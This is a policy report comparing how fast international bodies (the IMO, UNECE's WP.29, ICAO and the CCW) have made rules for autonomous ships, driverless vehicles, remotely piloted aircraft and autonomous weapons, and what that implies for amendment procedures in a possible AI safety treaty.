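The IMO took up autonomous ships at a time of confident forecasts. In June 2016 Oskar Levander, who led marine innovation at Rolls-Royce, predicted that a remote-controlled ship would be in commercial use by the end of the decade. In 2017 gCaptain reported plans for the Yara Birkeland to sail with a crew from late 2018, by remote control from 2019 and fully autonomously from 2020. But in February 2018 Søren Skou, then chief executive of the shipping company Maersk, said he did not expect to be allowed to run 400-metre container ships with nobody aboard.

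The target date for sailing the Yara Birkeland without a crew has moved several times. In 2017 it was about three years away. In 2021 Kongsberg, which supplied the ship's technology, announced a two-year test period that was to end with the ship's certification as autonomous. In 2023, almost eighteen months after the ship entered service, the project manager hoped to sail without a crew within about another two years, according to Maritime Danmark's *Yara Birkeland sejler fortsat med besætning* ("Yara Birkeland still sails with a crew"). By 2024 the crew had shrunk from five to three, Kongsberg reported, but the law still required people on the bridge.

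The remote operations centre has made more progress. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports that the operating company, Massterly, got approval in July 2025 to operate one ship from shore, and in October for each operator to handle two. In February 2026 it began a trial with three: the Yara Birkeland and two electric cargo ships, Marit and Therese, that cross the Oslofjord. All three still had bridge teams aboard.

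| Ship | Aim | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yara Birkeland, Norway | Full autonomy by 2020 | In service, bridge team aboard, supervised from shore |
| Marit, Norway | Crossing the Oslofjord without a crew | In service, two people aboard, awaiting final approval |
| Olympia Dream Seto, Japan | Autonomous navigation of a passenger ferry | In commercial service since December 2025, crew aboard |
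| Polaris ore carrier, South Korea | Empty bridge on the open ocean in low-risk conditions | Concept study |
| Reach Remote 1, Norway | Seabed surveys without a crew | Operated remotely with nobody aboard |

Levander's forecast came closest to being right for small craft. Reach Remote 1 is only 24 metres long and carries no cargo, and SINTEF reports that it needs 75% less crew than the larger ships it replaces. On the cargo ships and the ferry, automation has so far changed the crew's work more than it has removed the crew. MarineLink notes that even the Korean plan would not leave the bridge unstaffed for a whole voyage.

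Kei (2026) writes in *MASS Momentum* that the industry's attention has also shifted, from fully unmanned ships to a range of supervised and remotely supported operations. Kei is a vice president at the classification society ABS, which has a commercial interest in approving such systems, but his description fits the ships in the table. He also warns that the industry has no common benchmark for judging autonomous navigation systems and that crews' skills are not keeping up with the equipment.

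### Was the code late?

The voluntary code was roughly on time for the autonomous ships that have actually sailed, although it came about six years late by the forecasts of 2017. It took effect five months after the three-ship trial began, when large cargo ships without crews were still rare or experimental. Some parts may even be early, such as the provisions for operators who look after several ships, because the committee had little experience to base them on.

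The delay may also have improved the text. If the IMO had written a code quickly in 2018, it might have designed the rules for the crewless ships that companies were then promising. The adopted code applies to separate functions, which suits the partly crewed ships that owners are developing now. This was partly luck, since the committee had planned to finish sooner, but both it and the companies fell behind schedule.

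Slow rules may also have held the ships back. The classification societies think so, and SINTEF calls both the technology and the rules immature. The Yara Birkeland helps separate the two causes because it works between Norwegian ports. Norway could have approved it for that route without an IMO code, yet by early 2026 it still sailed with a bridge team. Proving the technology safe therefore seems to have taken much longer than its developers expected. The lack of international rules probably matters more for ships that cross borders.

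The IMO had time to write its rules because a cargo ship may not sail without its crew until a government agrees. The crew stays aboard while the owner collects evidence, so a late rule mostly costs the owner money. With a technology that companies can release without permission, people would be exposed to it while the rules were still being drafted.

### The security code of 2002

The IMO can move much faster. Two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, its Assembly called for a review of measures against terrorism, and governments agreed to hold a conference on maritime security in December 2002. The conference adopted the International Ship and Port Facility Security Code and a new SOLAS chapter to make it binding. Both took effect on 1 July 2004. Ships and ports had to assess their weaknesses, write a security plan, appoint a security officer and be ready to work at three levels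 of alert.

Tacit acceptance was no quicker than usual. The wait from adoption to entry into force was 18 months, almost exactly the legal minimum. The IMO saved its time before adoption, for several reasons:

- Hardly any government disputed that the subject was urgent, so it did not have to wait for the next two-year work period.
- The United States was writing its own law, which Congress passed in November 2002. Other states had to choose between a common code and whatever American ports would demand.
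- The drafters did not start from nothing. The IMO had issued security guidance after hijackers seized the cruise ship Achille Lauro in 1985, and its safety management code already used plans, responsible officers and audits.
- The code mostly requires procedures, which need less testing than new equipment, and puts much of the detail in a part that is only guidance.
- The committee's working group held extra meetings between sessions.

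Ports and governments then had trouble keeping up. According to the IMO's figures at the time, about 86% of ships and 69% of declared port facilities had approved security plans on the day the code took effect. Many of these approvals came in the last few weeks, which can't have left much time to check whether the plans would work. Some ports also refused seafarers shore leave or made it very difficult, although the code's preamble recognizes their need for it. The code required every ship it covered to have a security officer from the day it took effect, but international training standards for these officers became mandatory only in January 2008, three and a half years later.

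Those problems do not show that the IMO should have waited. In October 2002, two months before the conference, attackers rammed the oil tanker Limburg off Yemen with a boat full of explosives, so the threat to ships was real. But the IMO's speed depended on a shock and on a powerful state that was ready to act alone, and autonomous ships have had neither. The drafters of their code also had to settle who is responsible when nobody is aboard, which no existing code had answered.

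### Four sets of rules on one clock

The table compares the security code and the code for autonomous ships with the Polar Code and the ballast water treaty. Each timeline starts when the IMO took up the work, and that date is approximate for the Polar Code and the ballast water treaty. The Polar Code entry is for its safety part.

| Rules | Taken up | Adopted | In force | Months from agenda to adoption | Months from adoption to force |
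|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security code | November 2001 | December 2002 | July 2004 | 12 | 18 |
| Polar Code | Mid-2009 | November 2014 | January 2017 | About 65 | 25 |
| Autonomous ships, voluntary code | June 2017 | May 2026 | July 2026 | 107 | 1 |
| Autonomous ships, binding code (planned) | June 2017 | July 2030 | January 2032 | 157 | 18 |
| Ballast water treaty | About 1990 | February 2004 | September 2017 | About 168 | 162 |

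The last column mostly reflects legal procedure, since only the ballast water treaty had to be ratified. The time from agenda to adoption varied about fourteenfold within the same organization, so it depends heavily on how much governments agree and how urgent they consider the matter.

The table also shows that a voluntary code can save time. States could apply the code for autonomous ships within weeks of its adoption, more than five years before the binding version is due. But no procedure in the table would have helped much if the ships had arrived on the schedule projected in 2017. Only the security code went from the agenda to entry into force in less than three years.

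### AI on the same clock

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that cost $1 million in AI use when states adopted a rule would cost about $21,000 ($1 million ÷ 13^1.5) when the rule took effect after an 18-month acceptance period. Over the 31 months the security code took to go from agenda to entry into force, the cost would fall from $1 million to about $1,300.

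These are averages, and individual cases can differ widely from them. In one of Epoch AI's examples, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold fall.

The figure is good evidence of how quickly an ability can spread. When only a few companies can afford to do something, a government can watch them. If the price falls 47-fold before the rule applies, many more people can do it, and a rule written for a handful of large developers may miss most of them. Autonomous ships do not spread like this, because each new one would still need a hull, an owner and a certificate even if navigation software became 47 times cheaper.

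But the figure tracks the price of matching an old score, not the level of risk or how quickly the best models gain new abilities. A high score on a science test is also far from enough to cause harm, which may take materials, equipment and practical skill that have not become cheaper. Defenders benefit from lower prices too, for example when they search their own software for flaws. The trend could also slow.

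### Dates or capabilities?

One response is to tie rules to what a technology can do instead of to a date. For example, states could agree now that a developer must pass an outside security review once any of its models can break into a well-defended computer network without human help. The duty would begin when a model passed an agreed test, whether in three months or ten years. If progress was slow, as it was with autonomous ships, no developer would have to undergo a review early. Such a test also tracks the danger more closely than a threshold for computing power does.

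The trigger would work only if states had adopted the duty in advance. If they began negotiating only after a model passed the test, they would lose the time that the trigger was meant to save. The trigger would also need to be set somewhat below the dangerous level of ability, because developers and inspectors need time to act on the result.

Measurement is the main difficulty. A flag state can watch a ship hold its course, but a test of an AI model may understate what the model can do with better tools or instructions, so the trigger could fire too late. Once developers know the test, they may train models to do well or badly on it without changing the underlying risk. A test result is also much easier to dispute than a date, and developers would have a commercial reason to dispute it, possibly with their governments' support.

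Triggers also cover only the dangers that somebody has thought of, so the early half of Collingridge's dilemma remains. Nobody in 1908 would have written a trigger for lead in petrol. The air quality reviews did better because they forced officials to look at new evidence even without a warning, which led them to regulate smaller particles. This is a good reason to keep fixed review dates alongside triggers, and to let each review change the tests as well as the duties.

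The review dates would have to be close together. If AI prices kept falling 13-fold a year, they would fall about 370,000-fold between reviews held five years apart. A yearly review would be more realistic, although American agencies struggled to keep even to the five-year schedule. States would need to decide in advance who carries out the review, who pays for the evidence and what happens if the review is late.

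## How do other international bodies update rules for autonomous machines?

Other international bodies have dealt with similar machines under different voting rules. Comparing them with the IMO may help show how much of the IMO's delay came from its procedures and how much from the subject, which can't be determined from the IMO's record alone. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted rules for driverless vehicles. On 21 November, a conference in Geneva ended without agreeing to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons, thirteen years after states first took up the subject. International standards for operating remotely piloted aircraft began to apply on 26 November.

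### Vehicle rules and the 1958 Agreement

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) meets three times a year under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE). It issues most of its rules, called UN Regulations, under a 1958 treaty. When one government approves a type of headlamp or brake under a UN Regulation, the other governments that apply that regulation must accept the approval, so the manufacturer can sell the part in dozens of countries after one set of tests.

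A new regulation goes through three steps:

1. The parties to the 1958 Agreement vote on it in an administrative committee. It needs four fifths of the votes cast.
2. The UN Secretary-General notifies all parties, which then have six months to object. If more than a fifth of them do, the regulation fails, according to the treaty text that the European Commission (2015) attached to a proposal.
3. Otherwise the regulation enters into force for every party that did not object.

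If the agreement had 60 parties, 13 objections would stop a regulation, whereas it would take 21 to block a SOLAS amendment by number of objections alone. Regulations used to be easier to pass. Before a revision that took effect in 2017, two thirds of the votes were enough, according to the European Parliament, and an earlier United Nations text let a regulation through unless more than a third of the parties objected. The original agreement was even looser, allowing countries that agreed on a draft to bring it into force among themselves with at least five months' notice (United Nations, 1959). Changing the agreement itself is much harder, because a single objection within six months can stop an amendment under the article quoted by the United Nations (1994).

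A party can also decline particular regulations, or stop applying one after giving a year's notice. It can then no longer issue approvals under that regulation that other parties must accept. The EU votes on behalf of its 27 member states, so it can defeat a proposal alone.

The United States takes part in WP.29 but has not joined the 1958 Agreement. The usual explanation is that the agreement depends on government approval before sale, while American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the government tests some afterwards and can order recalls. This is probably not the whole reason, since the version of the agreement in force from 1995 already mentioned self-certified products. Joining would also mean accepting vehicles that foreign authorities had approved under rules the United States might not have chosen.

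The United States, China and Canada belong instead to a parallel 1998 agreement, under which WP.29 adopts "global technical regulations" by consensus. A government that votes for one must put it through its own rulemaking process, but doesn't have to adopt it.

### The driverless vehicle regulation

WP.29 adopted two sets of rules on automated driving in June 2026, according to *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) by FIA, the international federation of motoring organizations. One is a global technical regulation under the 1998 Agreement. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, under the 1958 Agreement. It covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), and was adopted on 24 June, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

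UN News (2026) reports that the regulation requires an automated system to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The manufacturer has to make a "safety case", a structured argument that the system is safe enough for the conditions in which it will drive. The evidence for it comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The manufacturer also needs an audited safety management system, a safety data recorder in each vehicle, and a way to monitor and report how the vehicles perform after sale.

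Flag states approve autonomous ships in much the same way, with the same risk that two authorities will judge similar evidence differently. Mutual recognition makes this risk more serious for vehicles, because a lenient authority's approval counts in every country that applies the regulation. However, manufacturers will have to report from the start on vehicles in use, while the IMO has not yet agreed on a form for reporting on ships.

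Regulation No. 185 can't enter into force until the parties have had six months to object. WP.29 adopted an earlier regulation, on systems that keep a car in its lane, in June 2020, and it took effect in January 2021. The same interval would bring the new one into force in January 2027. UN News expected it to enter into force in roughly a month, and the trade magazine Autonomous Vehicle International gave a similar date. The one-month estimate may have referred to the global technical regulation, which has no objection period.

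UNECE's draft rules for automated driving systems took "a decade of technological maturation and regulatory groundwork" and two years of intensive drafting, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. A working party approved the drafts in January 2026. GlobalAutoRegs shows that some passages were still in square brackets in March, which usually means the wording is unsettled. WP.29 still kept to its plan to vote in June.

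The IMO took about twice as long to draft its voluntary code. One reason is that the IMO finished reviewing its old rules before it started drafting, while WP.29 revised its old rules and wrote the new ones at the same time. WP.29 wanted to finish adapting its existing regulations to automated driving at the same June session, according to another GlobalAutoRegs page. A Council of the EU paper lists proposed changes to almost a hundred regulations for that meeting, though many of the changes probably had other purposes.

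WP.29 also had a narrower task. It regulates how manufacturers build vehicles, while road traffic treaties and national law determine who counts as the driver. The IMO had to set technical requirements and settle who the master is and where the master is located, all in the same code.

### Aviation standards

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, puts its technical rules in 19 annexes to the 1944 Chicago Convention. The members elect a Council of 36 states, and two thirds of the Council (24 states) can adopt or amend an annex for the whole membership.

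The Council then sends the text to all members. Under Article 90 of the convention, it takes effect after three months, or longer if the Council so decides, unless a majority of members register disapproval. That would currently take 97 governments, so members are unlikely to block a standard together.

A state can opt out alone much more easily. Under Article 38, a state that finds it impracticable to comply with a standard must notify ICAO of how its own practice differs. If the Council amends a standard and the state does not intend to change its own rules to match, the state must give notice within 60 days of the amendment's adoption. The annexes also contain recommended practices, which are only advice.

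A government that files a difference is legally free to depart from an ICAO standard, but it has a strong commercial reason not to, because doing so can hurt its airlines and manufacturers. Other states have to recognize an aircraft's certificate only if it meets ICAO's minimum standards. If the certificate records a shortfall, the aircraft needs permission from each country it enters.

Article 8 of the 1944 Chicago Convention prohibits flying a pilotless aircraft over another state's territory without that state's special authorization. This requirement has not been disputed in aviation, and Argentina wanted coastal states to have a similar right of consent over the more autonomous ships.

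ICAO set up a study group on unmanned aircraft in 2007 and a panel of experts in 2014. The panel consulted about fifteen other expert groups on the operating standards and went through eight rounds of coordination, according to Unmanned Airspace's *ICAO RPAS panel approves Annex 6 Part IV*. The Council adopted the rules in stages:

| Standards | Adopted | Effective | Applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
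| Certification of aircraft and remote pilot stations | 2021 | 12 July 2021 | 26 November 2026 |
| International operations, including operators' certificates | 18 March 2024 | 22 July 2024 | 26 November 2026 |

Freight News gives the dates and scope of the certification standards, and standart.aero's *Operation of Aircraft. Part IV. International Operations* gives the dates of the operating standards. A standard becomes effective when the disapproval period ends, and becomes applicable when states are due to follow it.

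The legal step for the operating standards took only four months, but states then had another 28 months to prepare. The wait for the certification standards was 64 months, longer than most waits caused by the four-year cycle under SOLAS. The Council probably chose one date for both because a certified aircraft is of little use without a certified operator. ICAO said the operating standards put the last "basic building blocks" of the framework in place.

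The long wait also leaves time to correct the standards. The Council of the EU (2026) lists a first amendment to the operating standards for adoption at an ICAO Council session that ended in April 2026, almost eight months before the standards applied.

The standards cover aircraft that a pilot flies from the ground, in controlled airspace and at controlled airports. ICAO has left for later the harder problem of aircraft that fly themselves with no pilot able to intervene. The rules took nineteen years from the first study group, even though they cover only flights with a pilot.

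### Consensus on weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980 restricts particular weapons through five separate protocols. Its 128 parties must adopt any new protocol by consensus, as the convention itself was adopted, so a single government can block it. Once adopted, a protocol enters into force six months after just 20 states have consented to it, and it binds only the states that consent.

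The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They held informal meetings each year from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and then handed the subject to a group of governmental experts. In 2023 they asked the group to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding (United Nations, 2025). The group's chair kept a draft that delegations revised at each session. In December 2025 the wording in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) was still provisional, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

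The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, and 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article, describes the contents. In the report, an autonomous weapon is one that can identify, select and attack a target without its operator's intervention. Responsibility for using the weapon cannot pass to a machine, and governments should keep these weapons under responsible human command. They should limit the types of target and the duration and area of use, and be able to stop the weapons where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too readily.

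Much of this resembles the IMO's code, with its operational envelope and its human master. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, thought the group had mostly restated general principles of existing law. It pointed out that a ban on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict had wide support but was left out of the final text.

### The review conference of November 2026

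The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with several rival plans for the next stage. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that Elmer Schialer of Peru, chair-designate of one of the conference's committees, had proposed a draft protocol by 2028. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted one by 2027.

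| Plan | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States argued that governments can apply a non-binding document without waiting for ratification, and can revise it as technology and military practice change. The IMO's voluntary code, which took effect within weeks of its adoption, gives this argument some support. But the United States also proposed the slowest timetable, with a report to the next review conference in 2031, and its plan, unlike the IMO's, had no date for a binding version. Russia argued that existing law already covered autonomous weapons,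 according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text grew weaker during the last night. Supporters of a treaty first gave up the word "protocol". By two in the morning on Saturday, 21 November, the draft was a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. Løvold favours a treaty, but the adopted wording is consistent with his account.

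The experts will next meet from 1 to 5 March 2027. Their 2028 report is supposed to recommend whether the instrument should be binding, and they must also agree on that by consensus. The Swiss ambassador who presided over the conference called the result a "significant step forward". It goes further than the 2023 mandate because the experts will now write a whole instrument and not only its elements. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

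Three weeks earlier, states had voted on the same subject in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where a resolution needs only a majority. A resolution calling on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations passed by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The resolution isn't binding, so the five states that opposed it lost little when it passed.

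### Procedure, military stakes and trade

| | Vehicles, 1958 Agreement | Vehicles, 1998 Agreement | Aviation annexes | CCW protocols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote to adopt | Four fifths of votes cast | Consensus | Two thirds of a 36-state Council | Consensus |
| Collective block afterwards | More than a fifth of parties object within six months | None | A majority of members disapprove | None |
| Opt-out | Object, or stop with a year's notice | Decline to adopt it at home | File a difference | Do not join |
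| Time taken on autonomy | A decade of groundwork and two years of drafting, then about seven months | The same groundwork and drafting | 2007 to 2026 | 2013 to 2028 at the earliest |
| Binding force | Binds parties that apply it | Duty to consider it | Standards bind unless a state files a difference | Binds states that join |
| Commercial reason to comply | One approval opens many markets | Similar rules make exporting cheaper | Access to foreign airspace | Almost none |

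The two vehicle agreements come closest to isolating the effect of voting procedure, because WP.29 adopted closely related rules under both in the same week. One agreement required four fifths of the votes, while the other, the 1998 Agreement, required consensus. Canada, China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States all supported the rules, according to UN News. A consensus requirement therefore does not stop a rule when the governments that could veto it want it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the 1998 Agreement demands less of its parties, which gives a doubtful government less reason to object.

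In 1995 the CCW's parties used the same procedure to adopt a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them in war. By May 2026 the protocol had 111 parties. Blinding lasers were probably easy to give up because armies had other ways to do the same job. Autonomous targeting may be much more valuable, since it lets a drone keep attacking after an enemy has jammed its radio link.

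Both comparisons suggest that the subject matters more than the voting rule. But the consensus rule clearly affected the outcome in November 2026. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST. Under a two-thirds rule, 86 votes would have been enough even if all 128 parties had voted. The count comes from a campaign, and some states that were open to negotiations might not have voted for them. Even so, the experts would probably now have a mandate to write a protocol under that rule.

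The United States and Russia resisted that protocol even though neither would have had to join it. Opponents of the Net-Zero Framework faced a procedure that would bind them unless they objected. A CCW protocol binds only the states that agree to it, yet its opponents still fought over single words. They may have feared that a treaty would change what their allies were willing to buy or use alongside them. If so, a more generous opt-out would not have won them over.

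States that want a treaty can negotiate outside the CCW, as they did with anti-personnel landmines. They agreed on a ban in 1997 and it entered into force in March 1999, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all neighbours of Russia, gave notice that they would withdraw. Negotiating outside a consensus body can therefore produce a treaty quickly, but it doesn't bring in the governments with the most to lose, and members may leave when they feel threatened.

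Commercial need seems to explain why countries follow rules better than it explains how quickly the rules are made. Carmakers want approvals that other countries recognize, and airlines need to land abroad, so their governments have a reason to follow the rules even where they could opt out. Governments have no similar commercial reason to limit their armies' weapons. But aviation has strong commercial incentives and needs only 24 votes to adopt a rule, and its rules for remotely piloted aircraft still took nineteen years. Much of that time was probably spent on technical questions, such as how an aircraft with no pilot aboard avoids other aircraft and what it does when it loses its radio link.

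The IMO can also adopt rules by majority, and its members have a commercial reason to comply. Its slow progress on autonomous ships is therefore probably due more to the subject and the meeting calendar than to its voting rules. The Maritime Safety Committee drafted its voluntary code over seven sessions. WP.29, which meets three times a year, would have met about twelve times in the same period.

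## Could an international agreement on AI use the same methods?

Several proposals for governing AI already draw on the IMO, mostly on its audits of governments and its reliance on port inspection. They draw less on its procedure for amending treaties, which may be more useful because any technical rule about AI will soon need changing.

### What the proposals borrow

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies. Each government would license and supervise its own developers. The organization would check that the government's laws met a minimum standard and that it enforced them. The plan combines parts of three existing bodies:

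- The IMO audits its member states, and a state that falls short risks having its ships detained or refused entry in foreign ports.
- ICAO, the aviation agency, audits governments too. The United States can ban a country's airlines if its own review finds that the country does not meet ICAO standards.
- The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, tests results as well as laws. It judges countries against 11 outcomes and publishes lists of the weak ones.

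An uncertified country would lose trade. Certified countries would refuse goods whose supply chains used its AI, and could stop selling it advanced chips. A stronger version would require countries to impose these restrictions in order to be certified themselves. Treaties often go unenforced because no state wants the burden of punishing another, but here the punishment would apply by default. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the arrangement could collapse if a few large markets left.

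Certifying governments also means that countries with leading developers would not have to admit foreign inspectors, who might take secrets home. But the system would depend on national regulators, which can differ greatly, as flag states do. A government without the staff to supervise developers could ask the organization to do it, much as small flag states rely on classification societies.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) uses the same three bodies as models for monitoring governments. It also raises the possibility of inspecting large data centres the way the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield relies more on nuclear precedents and adds an agreement on chips modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposes an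 organization that would start as a forum for debate and take on regulatory powers as support grew.

Cihon and colleagues asked in 2020 whether one central body should govern AI. A central body can carry more political weight and be cheaper for small states to follow, but it can also be slow, and a bad design is hard to undo. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites their work on an alternative, a "regime complex", in which several institutions overlap.

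The World Internet Conference report borrows common standards, accident investigation and audits from shipping and aviation. But it warns that AI governance "cannot simply replicate existing institutional models" because AI acts with more autonomy, spreads across more fields and has effects that are harder to contain. It recommends reviewing safety standards regularly and having major economies recognize one another's test results. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led that report and co-wrote the proposal by Trager and colleagues, so the borrowing and the warning are compatible. But the warning is too general to show which of the IMO's methods would fail for AI.

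### The Council of Europe's convention

One binding treaty on AI has been open for signature since September 2024. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, and is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is not a safety treaty for the most capable models. It excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and exempts most research and development on systems not yet available for use.

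The convention was not in force in late October 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three from Council of Europe member states, and enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. Even if four more signatories ratified it in December 2026, it could not take effect before April 2027.

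Amending the convention would be harder still. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers has to approve an amendment, and then every party has to accept it. If all 21 signatories joined, an amendment accepted by only 20 of them would not take effect. This is even stricter than the two-thirds rule that kept the amendments to SOLAS 1960 from entering into force.

The drafters had some reason not to worry about this, because the convention's duties are so general that new technology will rarely make them obsolete. For example, parties must take measures "as appropriate" to promote the reliability of AI systems. Each party also declares how it will apply the convention to private companies, and may change that declaration at any time. The EU will apply it to them through its AI Act, which it can amend by itself. This works for broad principles, but the convention would be a poor place for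 a list of tests or a computing threshold that needed changing every year.

### A draft clause for 60 parties

Suppose 60 states agreed on a short AI safety treaty. Its articles would contain a few duties meant to last. Each party would license the developers of the most capable models, have outside evaluators test those models, report serious incidents to a common repository and accept audits of its regulator. A technical annex would contain the details that need regular updating, such as which models require a licence, which tests they must pass and how quickly developers must report an incident.

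Trager and colleagues, for example, suggested in 2023 that governments license models trained with more than 10^24 operations, and noted that the figure would need adjusting over time. A clause for making such adjustments could work like this:

1. Any party may propose an amendment to the annex. The secretariat circulates it two months before the vote.
2. The parties adopt it by two thirds of the votes cast, as long as at least half of all parties vote in favour.
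3. It counts as accepted after six months unless more than a third of the parties object.
4. Three months later it enters into force for every party that has not objected.
5. In an emergency, the parties may skip the two months' notice and adopt an amendment by three quarters of the votes cast, as long as two thirds of all parties vote in favour. It takes effect after 30 days for every party that has not objected, and lapses 18 months later.
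6. No amendment to the annex may create a charge or a fund, or go beyond the duties in the articles. The parties may not switch to a different acceptance procedure for a particular amendment.

| Step | Number needed among 60 parties |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adoption | 40 votes if every party votes, and never fewer than 30 |
| Blocking an ordinary amendment | 21 objections |
| Emergency adoption | 45 votes if every party votes, and never fewer than 40 |
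| Changing the articles | 40 formal acceptances, binding only the parties that accept |

Suppose researchers found that models well below the licensing threshold could break into hospital networks, and the parties adopted a lower threshold on 1 March 2028. Under the ordinary track, it would bind them from 1 December. The emergency track would bring that date forward to 31 March, but the new threshold would lapse at the end of September 2029. The ordinary track takes at least eleven months, including the notice before the vote, so the parties would have about seven months to draft a permanent version if it was to take effect before the emergency one lapsed.

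The ordinary wait of nine months is half the SOLAS minimum. Even so, at their recent rate of decline, AI prices would fall to about a seventh of their current level in that time. The six-month objection period is the same as for UN vehicle regulations. The clause has no four-year cycle because a developer can usually change its tests or reporting faster than a shipyard can change a hull. If companies wanted predictable dates, the parties could bring amendments into force only each January and July, which would add less than six months to the wait.

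The minimum of 30 votes prevents a small group from adopting an amendment. With the SOLAS quorum of one third, 20 parties could meet and 14 of them could adopt an amendment for all 60. The minimum also determines when the objection stage matters. If 40 parties vote in favour, the other 20 are too few to block the amendment unless another party changes sides. If only 30 vote in favour, the parties that opposed the amendment, abstained or stayed away can still block it. An emergency amendment always has at least 40 votes, so the draft omits the collective block, which would serve no purpose there.

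The emergency track would be the hardest part to negotiate. Few parliaments can change a law in 30 days, so each government would have to give its regulator the necessary powers when it joined. A group of states could also present a commercial restriction as an emergency measure, although it would need 40 votes and the restriction would expire. The last rule in the draft is a response to the dispute over the Net-Zero Framework, in which opponents attacked both the planned fund and the acceptance procedure.

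### Computing capacity in place of tonnage

SOLAS lets parties with half of the world's fleet, measured by tonnage, block an amendment. In an AI treaty, the obvious substitute for tonnage is computing capacity, meaning the combined power of the AI chips in each country.

No flag comes close to half of world tonnage. *Maritime and other transport*, from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, puts the world fleet's capacity at 2.5 billion deadweight tons at the start of 2026. Liberia had 447 million, Panama 350 million and the Marshall Islands 318 million, or about 45% between them. The five largest registries had 58%, so the top four probably had just over half. Deadweight measures how much a ship can carry, while SOLAS uses gross tonnage, which measures the ship's size. The choice of measure makes little difference for Liberia, the largest registry, which had about 17% of gross tonnage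 in early 2025, according to allAfrica's *Liberia Retains Crown As World's Largest Shipping Registry*.

AI chips are much more concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China.

| | Merchant fleet | AI computing capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Largest share | Liberia, about 18% | United States, about 72% |
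| Another large share | Panama, about 14% | China, about 10% |
| Fewest states needed to reach half | Probably four | One |
| Recent growth | About 3.5% in a year | 3.3-fold a year |

With the SOLAS threshold of one half, the United States could block any amendment by itself. A higher threshold would help only a little. At 75%, the United States would need a partner with 3% of the world's capacity, and at 80%, it would need China or several smaller states. All other countries together hold only 28% of capacity, so at any threshold above that, including one half, the other 59 parties could not block an amendment by capacity without the United States.

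The test would also give odd results if the United States stayed out of the treaty. If it still counted world capacity, the parties could never reach half. If it counted only the parties' capacity and every other country joined, China would have about 36% and would need partners with another 14% to reach half.

The draft already lets the United States opt out of a rule alone, whereas an American veto would also stop the other 59 parties from adopting the rule for themselves. The argument for accepting a veto is that powerful states may not join a regime that gives them no extra influence, as Trager and colleagues point out, and that an annex the United States rejected would miss most of the world's AI chips.

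A compromise is to require a minimum number of objecting parties as well as a share of capacity. For example, an amendment could fail only if at least six parties, together holding half of the world's capacity, objected. The EU has a similar safeguard in its Council, where a blocking minority normally has to include at least four member states, however large their populations. The United States could then block an amendment only if it persuaded five others to object, which seems a fair test of whether an objection reflects more than one country's commercial interest.

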